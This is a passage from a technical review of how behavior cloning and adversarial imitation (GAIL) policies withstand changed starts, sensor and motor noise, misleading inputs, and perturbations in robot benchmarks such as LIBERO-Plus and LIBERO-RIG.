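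GAIL's 67 per cent depends on a detail of its reward. In the implementation that Reddy and colleagues used, the original version of GAIL gives a negative reward on every step and nothing once an episode is over, so it favours ending the episode quickly, which landing does. They removed this bias for their main comparison. With the bias left in, GAIL succeeded 98 per cent of the time from the new start, more than SQIL. From the usual start, the two versions of GAIL were almost level, at 95 and 93 per cent. MAGICAL avoids the problem by giving all runs of a task the same length.

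Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021, *IQ-Learn*) repeated the Lunar Lander experiment with a method that learns one function and derives both a policy and a reward from it. The method can train on demonstrations alone or with practice. They moved the start from the top centre of the screen to near the top left corner, but the demonstrations still began from the usual start. Without practice, the craft typically flew off the screen. With practice and 10 demonstrations, it first moved sideways to the centre and then landed as the expert did, with an average reward of 250. The result supports the value of practice, but it doesn't rank BC and GAIL because the paper reports no score for either under this shift.

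The Reacher task tests a change of goal. A simulated arm must reach a target that moves to a random place in each episode, and each demonstration shows a different target. The expert scores about 990. With 50 demonstrations, BC scored 325 and GAIL scored 440. IQ-Learn with practice scored 485 from 5 demonstrations and 926 from 50. Without practice, it scored 325 from 20 demonstrations.

GAIL's lead of 115 points over BC is small given that GAIL could train on an unlimited number of targets, while BC saw 50. Training in the environment apparently doesn't help much if the learned reward fails to connect the expert's movements with the target's position. IQ-Learn trained in the same environment and benefited much more.

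### Few later comparisons

Few studies since MAGICAL have tested frozen BC and GAIL policies side by side from changed starting states, and most later work varies only one of the two methods. *Diffusion Model-Augmented Behavioral Cloning* (2023) tested a simulated robot arm that picks up objects, randomly displacing the starting state and the goal. When the displacement doubled from level 1 to level 2, the success rate of the paper's own method fell by 26.1 per cent, while that of Diffusion Policy, another cloning method, started lower and fell by 35.3 per cent. These results show that robustness varies between cloning methods, but they don't show how GAIL compares. Recent tests of large robot policies also vary starting positions, but those policies are cloned too.

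*BC-IRL* (2023) tests whether a learned reward generalises to new goals better than a directly imitated policy does. It learns a reward for a reaching robot from goals in one region, then uses that reward to train new policies on goals in easy, medium and hard test regions. Because this reward re-optimisation takes place on the new goals, any advantage over the imitated policy would include the benefit of training on them.

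Labyrinth, a newer benchmark introduced in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025), would allow the missing comparison. It is a maze environment that keeps every test maze out of the training data. Experimenters can change the starting position and the walls independently. Because the best action in every state is known, they can see where a policy goes wrong as well as how often it fails.

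Its random starts and goals also stop a policy from doing fairly well just by choosing the most common actions, which would be "up" and "right" if every maze started at the bottom left and ended at the top right. Gavenski and Rodrigues also expect that showing the agent only its immediate surroundings could make new mazes easier, since a new maze may look familiar close up even when its full plan doesn't. In MAGICAL, the camera that moved with the robot similarly helped both methods, raising BC's pooled Layout score from 0.04 to 0.14 and GAIL's from 0.03 to 0.22.

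## What do sensor noise and motor noise do to cloned and adversarially trained policies?

A moved block or a new colour changes the scene once, before the run begins. Noise disturbs every step, and the policy's response to one disturbance helps to determine the state in which the next one arrives. The effect depends on where the noise enters. Write ε_t for a fresh random error at step t:

- Sensor noise: a_t = π(s_t + ε_t), and the next state follows T(·|s_t, a_t).
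- Motor noise: a_t = π(s_t), and the next state follows T(·|s_t, a_t + ε_t).
- Transition noise: a_t = π(s_t), the physics gives a next state s', and the run continues from s' + ε_t.

Take a car whose state s is its sideways distance from the lane centre. Each command shifts the car by a, and the policy is a = −ks, so k is the share of the offset that it tries to correct at once. Sensor noise then gives s_{t+1} = (1 − k)s_t − kε_t, while motor noise gives s_{t+1} = (1 − k)s_t + ε_t. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the car's offset after many steps has the following standard deviation:

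| Correction k | Sensor noise | Motor noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (gentle) | 0.33σ | 1.67σ |
| 1.0 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 1.8 (overshoots) | 3.00σ | 1.67σ |

The gentle policy responds little to sensor errors, but it corrects motor disturbances slowly. The steep policy turns each misreading into a large movement. Transition noise acts exactly like motor noise here, because a command adds directly to the position. The two differ in a larger body such as the simulated Hopper, which has 3 motor commands and 11 state variables, so transition noise can push it in directions that no single command could.

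The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a policy is. It is the smallest number L for which ‖π(s) − π(s')‖ ≤ L‖s − s'‖ for every pair of states. For a sensor error of 0.02:

- L = 2 allows a command error of at most 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.
- L = 50 allows a command error of up to 50 × 0.02 = 1, half of a command range from −1 to 1.

Neither the BC loss nor GAIL's objective contains a term that limits L.

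### Motor and transition noise

Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, tested frozen BC and GAIL policies under motor noise and transition noise, together with a planning method of their own, IMPLANT. IMPLANT starts from a finished GAIL run and keeps the policy, the discriminator-based reward r, and an estimate V of how much of that reward will follow from each state. At every step, the policy proposes B actions. A simulator plays each one forward for H steps, with the policy choosing the later actions, and the planner scores the result as

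Σ_{k=0}^{H−1} γ^k r(s_k, a_k) + γ^H V(s_H).

The robot carries out the first action of the best-scoring run, and the planner starts again from the resulting state. On Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, B was 20 and H was 50. On HalfCheetah, a running body with two legs, B was 2 and H was 10. The planner's simulator used the original physics without noise, so IMPLANT had no information about the changed environment. It did need a simulator and extra computing time at every step.

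Each learner had 4 expert trajectories, or 200 state-action pairs, and Qi and colleagues averaged the scores over five training runs. Under motor noise, with the standard deviation at the head of each column, the scores were:

| Task | Method | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | BC | 127 | 114 | 117 | 179 | 123 |
| | GAIL | 3,506 | 2,572 | 1,360 | 598 | 252 |
| | IMPLANT | 3,633 | 3,209 | 1,764 | 596 | 269 |
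| HalfCheetah | BC | −359 | −375 | −355 | −409 | −873 |
| | GAIL | 4,059 | 3,722 | 2,960 | 1,134 | −413 |
| | IMPLANT | 5,240 | 4,317 | 3,259 | 1,182 | −416 |
| Walker2d | BC | 153 | 152 | 144 | 55 | 10 |
| | GAIL | 3,847 | 3,603 | 2,626 | 608 | 185 |
| | IMPLANT | 4,403 | 3,666 | 2,816 | 596 | 214 |

Under transition noise they were:

| Task | Method | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
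| Hopper | BC | 127 | 123 | 116 | 137 | 114 |
| | GAIL | 3,506 | 3,209 | 2,672 | 1,377 | 616 |
| | IMPLANT | 3,633 | 3,557 | 2,844 | 1,301 | 598 |
| HalfCheetah | BC | −359 | −368 | −360 | −402 | −426 |
| | GAIL | 4,059 | 4,113 | 4,066 | 3,865 | 3,506 |
| | IMPLANT | 5,240 | 5,212 | 5,080 | 4,716 | 4,087 |
| Walker2d | BC | 153 | 162 | 156 | 145 | 119 |
| | GAIL | 3,847 | 3,835 | 3,689 | 2,096 | 856 |
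| | IMPLANT | 4,403 | 4,373 | 4,202 | 2,653 | 1,293 |

We can't judge BC's robustness from these rows. The expert scored 3,570, 9,892 and 4,585 on the three tasks, so BC had failed to learn any of them even before noise was added. A useful comparison would need enough demonstrations for BC to perform about as well as GAIL without noise. Ho and Ermon's results suggest that this is feasible on Hopper, where BC nearly matched GAIL when given 25 trajectories.

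In these tasks, where commands run from −1 to 1, motor noise of 0.2 lowered GAIL's score by 61 per cent on Hopper, 27 per cent on HalfCheetah and 32 per cent on Walker2d. Training in a noise-free simulator evidently gave limited protection. At the highest level of transition noise, GAIL kept 86 per cent of its score on HalfCheetah but only 18 per cent on Hopper and 22 per cent on Walker2d. A likely reason for the difference is that a fall ends the run for Hopper and Walker2d, while HalfCheetah can carry on after a stumble.

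Planning with IMPLANT scored higher than GAIL in most settings with little or moderate noise, but some of that lead existed without noise. At a motor noise of 0.1, IMPLANT kept a larger share of its noise-free score than GAIL on Hopper (88 per cent against 73) but a smaller share on HalfCheetah (82 against 92) and Walker2d (83 against 94). By 0.5 the two methods were almost level on all three tasks. The planner assumes that every command takes effect exactly, so its forecasts get worse as the noise grows.

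Qi and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the demonstration data while GAIL trained. This made little difference at a motor noise of 0.2, where the policies scored 1,449 on Hopper, 2,806 on HalfCheetah and 2,570 on Walker2d. Adding noise to recorded demonstrations doesn't add any examples of an expert recovering from a disturbance.

### Sensor noise

The obvious remedy for sensor noise is to make the policy's actions change less when its input changes slightly. Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, applied this idea to GAIL in two ways. Both use a local version of the Lipschitz condition, which compares each state only with states within a small radius.

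One version penalises the discriminator. For each state-action pair in the training data, an optimiser takes ten gradient steps to look for the small change δ in the state, no longer than a set radius, that alters the discriminator's output most. The penalty is the average size of that alteration,

R_D = average of |D(s + δ, a) − D(s, a)|,

and discriminator training keeps it low while still separating the learner from the expert. The other version penalises the policy itself. It looks for the small change in state that most alters the policy's distribution over actions, and measures the alteration by the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric distance between probability distributions.

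Penalising the policy has an obvious rationale. Penalising the discriminator needs an argument, because nobody uses the discriminator once training ends. Memarian and colleagues argue through the optimal action-value function Q*(s,a), which is the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose that the reward has Lipschitz constant L, and that the effect of a small displacement on later expected rewards grows by at most a factor C per step. Then, for a state with N variables,

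‖∇_s Q*(s,a)‖ ≤ √N · L · Σ_k (γC)^k,

which is finite when γC is below 1. In a deterministic world, C ≤ 1 roughly means that two nearby runs of the optimal policy don't move apart.

The bound is loose. With Hopper's 11 variables, γ = 0.99 and C = 1, it allows Q* to be about 330 times as steep as the reward. It also applies only to Q*, and a policy can change abruptly even when Q* changes slowly. For example, if turning right has value s and turning left has value −s, both values change slowly with s, but the best action switches when s crosses zero. The theorem therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a smoother discriminator leads to a smoother policy.

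The experiments give better support. Memarian and colleagues trained policies on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, then added Gaussian noise to every state variable at test time. Ordinary GAIL deteriorated quickly as the noise grew. In the main experiments, policies trained with either penalty deteriorated more slowly, and those with the policy penalty stayed well ahead over a wide range of noise levels. They also did better than GAIL policies trained with noisy observations. In their measurements, policies whose action distributions changed less within a given radius of a state coped better with noise of about that size. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the scores.

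In one clear exception, the discriminator penalty gave no benefit on HalfCheetah when the search for δ limited the largest change in any single variable instead of the overall length of the change. All the test noise was random, which is milder than an image perturbation chosen to mislead the policy.

Memarian and colleagues did not test BC. The policy penalty does not depend on a discriminator, however, so BC could also use it on the demonstrated states. If GAIL with the penalty beat plain BC under sensor noise, the advantage might come from the penalty rather than from adversarial training.

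### Misleading inputs

A policy can also depend on an input that has nothing to do with the task. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a cloned driving policy whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the clone can fit the data by braking when the light is on. A clone that learns this won't start braking on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

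De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification; later papers mostly call it causal confusion. More demonstrations of the same kind do little to remove it, and testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal it, because the light and the braking go together there too. They showed this by adding the previous action to the inputs of clones on several standard tasks. All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. On MountainCar, Hopper and the video game Pong, the clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the clones without it but played worse.

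The same pattern appears in driving results that de Haan and colleagues take from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. One clone received the car's recent path as an extra input and the other didn't:

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The clone with more information predicted the expert better and drove worse.

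De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network on random subsets of the inputs, so that it contains a policy for every possible guess about which inputs matter. They then test the guesses, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree or by running the policies and comparing their true rewards. Plain BC can't query the expert or see the true reward. Later methods require less. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no contact with the environment during training, but deals only with clones that repeat their previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find out which inputs to hide. On CartPole and Reacher, its policies came close to those of a clone whose confusing inputs had been removed by hand.

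Recent work on camera-based robots still faces this problem. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee-making robot whose training scenes always have a bowl beside the cup. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of the human demonstrator's gaze to steer the clone towards the relevant part of the image.

Practice under GAIL may expose such a mistake. A car that waited for the brake light would keep hitting pedestrians, and the discriminator would penalise states that the expert never visited. But this protection should hold only if the cue works the same way in the test as in practice. Qi and colleagues tested two cases where it doesn't. In one, the policy received its own previous action as an extra input during training, but random numbers in its place at test time. In the other, an extra input switched to 1 during training whenever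 the robot moved fast enough, but stayed at 0 throughout the test.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, no extra input | 3,506 | 4,059 | 3,847 |
| GAIL, previous action replaced by noise | 579 | 1,367 | 2,052 |
| GAIL, speed signal switched off | 1,733 | 2,492 | 2,628 |
| IMPLANT, no extra input | 3,633 | 5,240 | 4,403 |
| IMPLANT, previous action replaced by noise | 1,717 | 3,890 | 3,891 |
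| IMPLANT, speed signal switched off | 3,642 | 5,465 | 4,527 |

GAIL lost between 32 and 83 per cent of its score. BC never scored above 209, but it had not learned the tasks in the first place. The adversarial objective doesn't stop a policy from relying on an irrelevant input. This test differs from de Haan and colleagues', in which the extra input still matched the previous action and the clone failed anyway.

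Planning helped much more here than it did against motor noise. IMPLANT performed no worse with the speed signal switched off. One probable reason is that the planner's simulator still supplied the extra input as in training, so the faulty input could spoil only the proposals for the immediate action, and the planner could reject the bad ones. This explanation fits Hopper and Walker2d, which had 20 proposals per step, better than HalfCheetah, which had only two. Qi and colleagues report an average improvement of 52 per cent over the closest baseline across all their changed test conditions, and much of that improvement comes from the tests with misleading inputs.

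### Disturbing the expert on purpose

GAIL learns to recover by making mistakes during training. A clone can get similar experience if the expert has to recover while recording the demonstrations. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands as the robot carries them out. The robot drifts off course, the expert corrects it, and the clone learns from the corrections. In the earlier lane example, the noise would sometimes push the car to the edge, and the recordings would show the expert steering back.

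DART chooses the noise to resemble the clone's likely errors. It collects some demonstrations, trains a clone, and compares the clone's commands with the expert's in the recorded states. If the clone tends to get one joint wrong, the next demonstrations have more noise on that joint. A scaling factor sets the overall amount of noise, because a clone usually makes larger errors in use than on the recordings.

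On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART matched DAgger, which asks the expert to label states the learner has reached. BC scored lower than either method on Walker and Humanoid. DART's noise reduced the expert's score on Humanoid by only 5 per cent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran to collect data scored over 80 per cent below the expert. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. With 40 demonstrations from each person, BC succeeded 49 per cent of the time and DART 79 per cent. Doubling the noise reduced DART's success rate to 72 per cent, perhaps because the people found the robot harder to control.

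More recent theory explains why changing the data may be necessary. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, start from lower bounds that Simchowitz and colleagues proved the same year for continuous actions. The key concept is stability, which means that two runs end up close together if they start slightly apart and receive nearly the same commands. Suppose a clone makes a new error of 0.001 at every step. The total settles at about 0.01 if the system shrinks old errors by 10 per cent per step, but reaches about 138 after 100 steps if the system enlarges them by 10 per cent per step.

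Some bodies are stable only because the expert keeps correcting them. In the worst of these cases, no algorithm that learns only from undisturbed expert demonstrations can avoid errors that grow exponentially with task length. This result doesn't cover GAIL, because GAIL also practises in the environment. Even when a body is stable by itself, in some cases errors grow exponentially under every smooth policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. A low Lipschitz constant limits the immediate effect of a sensor error but doesn't guarantee that the errors will die out.

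Zhang and colleagues show that disturbing the expert avoids this growth, provided that the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert itself recovers from small disturbances. When half of the demonstrations have injected noise of size σ and half are clean, their bound is

error over the whole run ≲ T · σ⁻² · imitation error on the mixed data,

where T is the number of steps. The error now grows at most in proportion to T. The noise can't be arbitrarily large, because the proof depends on the system being nearly linear close to the expert's path.

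The recordings must contain the command the expert intended, because cloned HalfCheetah policies failed badly when they learned from the disturbed commands. Some demonstrations should also be free of disturbances, since disturbed runs follow a slightly different path and may leave the normal one poorly covered.

Their theory also suggests that DART's careful shaping of the noise is unnecessary. A clone's errors act through the motors, so motor noise pushes the body in the same directions as those errors do, and pushes it furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest. The demonstrations therefore contain the most corrections where the clone needs them most. On HalfCheetah, large enough unshaped noise did about as well as DAgger and DART, and on Humanoid it was more reliable than either.

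Laskey and colleagues had found instead that unshaped noise performed poorly. The two studies may disagree because they used different amounts of noise. Laskey and colleagues fixed the standard deviation at 1 for every command, while the largest HalfCheetah setting that Zhang and colleagues describe is about 0.4 per command.

The other remedy that Zhang and colleagues analyse is action chunking, in which the policy issues several commands before it reads the sensors again. It needs no new demonstrations, and it keeps errors from growing exponentially when the body is stable by itself, as a robot arm can be when a low-level controller holds it to its target positions. On HalfCheetah, which lacks such a controller, chunking made the clone much worse. Chunking also has a drawback under motor noise, because the policy can't correct a disturbance until the chunk ends.

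We can only infer how far disturbed demonstrations remove GAIL's advantage, because the main experiments in both papers compare them with BC and DAgger, not GAIL, and add no noise at test time. Disturbed demonstrations largely correct the drift that makes plain BC lose to GAIL in an unchanged environment. They should also prepare a clone well for motor noise of about the injected size, possibly better than GAIL's practice in a noise-free simulator. They don't prepare it in the same way for faulty sensors, since the clone still learns from accurate readings. Small disturbances would also rarely take an expert as far off course as the sideways start in Car Racing.

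## How well do large cloned robot policies withstand perturbation?

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. Most VLAs learn primarily by cloning demonstrations, so tests of VLAs are the main current evidence on how robust behavior cloning (BC) is at scale.

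In several of the earlier experiments, BC failed even before anything was changed. The better VLAs succeed more than 95 per cent of the time on LIBERO, a set of 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, so a drop after a change means that they now fail at tasks they could do before.

### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) altered LIBERO in seven ways to make 10,030 task variants and tested ten frozen VLAs on them. Three of the ten were versions of OpenVLA-OFT. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) later ran a newer VLA, ABot-M0, once on every variant. ABot-M0 had been trained for the standard LIBERO tasks and got no further training. The table gives success rates in per cent, with averages calculated from the ten models' scores.

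| Change | Average of ten VLAs | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 90.6 | 97.1 | 96.75 |
| Camera viewpoint | 26.1 | 56.4 | 65.67 |
| Robot's starting pose | 26.6 | 31.9 | 60.77 |
| Sensor noise | 49.1 | 75.8 | 90.19 |
| Object layout | 58.5 | 74.2 | 79.08 |
| Wording of the instruction | 62.8 | 79.5 | 83.86 |
| Lighting | 67.1 | 88.7 | 94.92 |
| Background textures | 71.6 | 93.3 | 94.05 |
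| All variants | 49.9 | 69.6 | 80.03 |

Moving the camera and changing the starting pose reduce performance the most, for ABot-M0 as well as for the older models. The rows aren't on a common scale, though, because some variants swing the camera tens of degrees around the workspace and there is no obvious way to define an equal change in wallpaper. "Sensor noise" here means blur and other image distortions, so the 90.19 per cent figure doesn't measure robustness to joint-sensor errors.

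Of the two object-layout changes, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected several of the models, but moving the target object lowered their scores considerably. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually is. The MAGICAL policies had a similar weakness when their workspace was rearranged.

The fairly good scores for reworded instructions are misleading, because a policy that ignores its instructions will also withstand a change in their wording. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

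Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under changed viewpoints fell from 56.4 to 10.4 per cent. The wrist camera moves with the robot's hand, so it gives the same close view of the object wherever the other camera is.

### Changes to the robot's hardware and set-up

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang et al., 2026) kept the tasks the same and varied the robot's hardware and set-up along eleven axes. Four axes change the cameras' position, angle or lens. The other seven cover the robot's base, table height, gripper pads, camera-to-arm calibration, strength of motor response, control rate, and noise in the arm's reported position. Each axis had five levels of severity, and each of nine VLAs ran 500 times per condition. Across the eight models that ran on all the tasks, average success fell from 93.2 per cent to 91.4 at the mildest level, 76.7 at the middle level and 50.9 at the most severe.

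The next table gives results for five of the models, as percentages averaged over the five levels. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT after further training on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes.

| | No change | Camera position | Rotated commands | Actuation gain | Control rate | Noise in reported pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 93.2 | 84.6 | 96.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 41.9 | 97.1 |
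| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 91.0 | 66.1 | 96.4 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 91.1 | 65.3 | 96.8 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 29.5 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 55.7 | 92.7 |

An actuation gain error makes every movement too large or too small, here by 5 to 50 per cent. This is a change of dynamics, and most of the models lost only 4 to 7 points. Feedback probably explains why. In the earlier lane example, a car at distance s from the centre corrects by −ks. If its steering responds with strength 1 + d, then

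s_{t+1} = (1 − (1 + d)k) s_t.

With k = 0.5, the car normally halves its offset on each step. If the response is 50 per cent too weak, 75 per cent of the offset remains after a step, and if it is 50 per cent too strong, 25 per cent remains. The car reaches the centre in both cases. The robot arm has less room for error when closing on an object. At the most severe level, the models Cosmos Policy and MolmoAct fell to 62 and 55 per cent.

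Changes in the control rate reduced success far more. The policies had learned to issue 20 commands a second, and at 5 a second their average success was 15.3 per cent, the lowest score for any axis at that level. Cui and colleagues had predicted that this axis would be mild.

Cui and colleagues trace the failure to overshoot. At the normal rate of 20 commands a second, the arm completes only about 17 per cent of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to command much larger movements than needed. At the slower rate, the arm completes about 64 per cent. When the team replayed one sequence of eight commands at both rates, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at the normal rate and 17.4 cm at the slower one.

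OpenVLA-OFT also issues commands in chunks of eight and uses new camera images only between chunks. The interval between images is 0.4 seconds at the normal rate and 1.6 seconds at 5 commands a second. At the slower rate, it kept about 10 per cent of its normal success rate. Allowing four times as long for the task raised this to 21 per cent, while restoring the usual interval between images raised it to 80 per cent. Chunking can keep a cloned policy's errors from compounding when the robot's body is stable by itself, but it therefore reduces success when a chunk takes longer than it did in training.

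### Does noise in the reported pose matter?

According to Cui and colleagues, errors of up to 5 cm and 8 degrees in the reported position of the hand made almost no difference to most policies. Three of the nine models never receive this information. The others mostly seem to locate the arm from camera images. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate did not change even when the reported position was completely wrong, though Cui and colleagues tested this on only one group of tasks. X-VLA was the exception and lost 20 points at the most severe level. It commands absolute positions for the hand, so it depends on an accurate report of where the hand is.

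In these tests only the policy received the false position, while the controller that moves the joints still had the true one. When Cui and colleagues gave the controller the noisy position too, an error of 2 cm cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96 to 47 per cent. A faulty joint sensor in a real robot would affect both, so the near-perfect scores in the last column of the table overstate robustness to that fault.

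Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, report almost the opposite. They tested seven VLAs under 22 perturbations, one at a time, at three levels. With noise in the reported hand pose, the models retained on average 39 per cent of their normal success, less than under any other perturbation except a partly covered camera. An error of 1 cm and 5 degrees lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 92.5 to 52 per cent.

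Their strongest setting has larger rotation errors than Cui and colleagues' (15 degrees against 8), but that can't explain the loss at their mildest setting. Some of the difference may come from the test software. In LIBERO-MOR, saving the camera images as high-quality JPEGs lowered π0.5's success from 97 to 74.5 per cent, a drop that is hard to believe for such a slight change. The same model scored 75.5 per cent with one irrelevant object on the table but 93 per cent with five. The perturbed runs may therefore have differed from the normal ones in some other way. Cui and colleagues' result is more credible, at least for OpenVLA-OFT, because they made direct checks on that model.

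If something did lower all the perturbed scores, comparing levels of the same perturbation is safer than comparing them with the unperturbed score. π0.5's success rate fell from 72.5 per cent when commands were delayed by one step to 63.5 per cent with a delay of three steps and 35 per cent with five. It did not fall with larger changes to the mass and friction of the objects, and was 66.5 per cent when these varied by up to about a quarter and 71 per cent when they varied by up to a factor of two. Most LIBERO tasks involve picking up an object and putting it down, and the object stays still until the robot touches it, so success depends much less on the physics than it does in running on one leg.

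### Why altered training images don't help with invisible faults

Fei and colleagues tried to make OpenVLA-OFT more robust by training it on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate across all LIBERO-Plus variants rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from changed viewpoints, where the rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. With changed starting poses, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

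LIBERO-RIG then tested the resulting model, OFT-Plus, on faults absent from that training. Averaged over the five levels, OFT-Plus beat OpenVLA-OFT by 20 points when the main camera was in a new position and by 17 when it pointed in a new direction. The two models were within a point of each other when the fault was in the motors' strength, the control rate or the calibration. They were also level when the wrist camera had shifted, which alters the image, but in a way that the training hadn't included.

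The reason lies in what altered images teach. Take an image o and a distorted version o' of the same scene. The expert's action a is the right answer for both, so the training pushes the policy towards

π(o') = π(o) = a.

Training a policy to give the same command for different-looking images teaches it to ignore visual distortion. This training can't teach it to correct a calibration fault that rotates every command by 25 degrees, because the first image is unchanged while the right command is now rotated 25 degrees the other way. The policy would have to infer the fault from the arm moving in the wrong direction, which takes some memory of earlier commands and examples of the fault in training.

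A policy without this ability can still correct the arm's position with each new observation. But if the direction is 25 degrees off, a chunk of commands meant to move the hand 4.8 cm will leave it about 2 cm from the intended place, which may be enough to miss a grasp. At this level, the models' average success was 28 per cent. X-VLA, which uses absolute targets, scored 96.8 per cent over the whole axis. Cui and colleagues suggest that absolute targets help because the fault distorts the gap between hand and target, which shrinks as the hand approaches, whereas errors in relative movements can add up. X-VLA also differs from the other models in ways besides its commands, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

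### When several changes coincide

A robot moved to a new room may face new lighting, a new camera angle and a different starting pose all at once. Its success rate under each change alone doesn't determine how well it will do under all of them together. Suppose a policy succeeds from 90 per cent of starting states under each of six changes, tested separately. It will pass all six tests from 53 per cent of the states (0.9⁶) if the failures are independent, and from 90 per cent if the same states fail every time. Neither figure is the success rate when all six changes are made at once.

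Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, measured this directly for six VLAs. They took 400 starting states and ran each policy from every one of them under six separate changes: camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motor response and wording. Then they applied the same six changes together. An "emergent failure" is a starting state from which the policy passes all six separate tests but fails the combined one. A "compensated success" is one from which it fails at least one separate test but passes the combined one. As percentages of the 400 states, some of their results were:

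| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.5 | 13.75 | +0.25 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5 | 12.5 | −4.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75 | 8.75 | −1.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75 | 11.75 | −11.0 |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25 | 13.25 | −7.0 |

The net effect for OpenVLA-OFT was almost zero, yet the outcome changed for more than a quarter of the starting states. VLA-JEPA failed the mild combined test from only 13 per cent of the states, but it had passed every separate test from three-quarters of those states.

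Some of the compensated successes may be luck. Three of the policies, including π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random. Suppose such a policy has a 95 per cent chance of success in every test, separate or combined. It will pass all six separate tests only 74 per cent of the time, so about 25 per cent of states will look like compensated successes and about 4 per cent like emergent failures. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for these policies and found that both rates changed by less than 3 points, but the rates would also be stable if the results were due to chance.

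π0.5 and VLA-JEPA had more emergent failures than compensated successes. Luck should produce far fewer, so it is a poor explanation for these failures. Combining the changes must have made some starting states harder for both policies, although π0.5's net loss shrank from 7 points to 3 in the repeat. OpenVLA-OFT makes no random choices, so its changed outcomes need another explanation.

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes. Under a pair, it consistently kept a smaller share of its normal success than the product of the shares it kept under each change alone. So if two changes each left it with 80 per cent of its normal success, the pair would leave it with less than 64 per cent. They compared only overall success rates, which can't show whether the extra failures came from states that had been safe before.

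### Images altered to mislead the policy

All these perturbations could happen by accident in any workshop. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) studied "adversarial" perturbations, which someone designs to make the policy fail. This sense of the word is unrelated to adversarial imitation. The researchers added the same faint pattern to every camera image and tested five cloning algorithms on three simulated tasks. The policies were single-task specialists, not VLAs.

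Vanilla BC (plain regression from image to action) and LSTM-GMM, which adds a memory and can represent several possible actions, were the most vulnerable. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, Vanilla BC's success rate fell from 97 to 7 per cent and LSTM-GMM's fell from 95 to 0. Diffusion Policy, which gradually refines a random sequence of actions, fell from 100 to 47 per cent. VQ-BeT, which chooses from a learned vocabulary of movements, fell from 100 to 41. Implicit BC, which scores many candidate actions and takes the best, fell only from 76 to 69.

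Implicit BC was the least vulnerable, but only on that task. It had hardly learned the two harder tasks, succeeding at most 2 per cent of the time before any perturbation. The other four algorithms' success rates fell to 5 per cent or less on both. Kalra and colleagues think that the random sampling implicit BC uses to find its actions may protect it.

Random patterns within the same limits did little harm to any algorithm except LSTM-GMM, so a policy that performs well under random image noise may still fail against a pattern designed to attack it. Patterns designed for one algorithm often worked against others too, especially on the harder tasks, so keeping a policy's details secret gives only limited protection.

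### Cloning followed by reinforcement learning

None of these benchmarks includes a policy trained by adversarial imitation, such as GAIL. They show how cloned policies degrade, sometimes severely, but not whether GAIL policies would degrade less. GAIL policies might have failed under the same perturbations. For instance, a new camera angle would be just as unfamiliar to a GAIL policy trained with only the old one.

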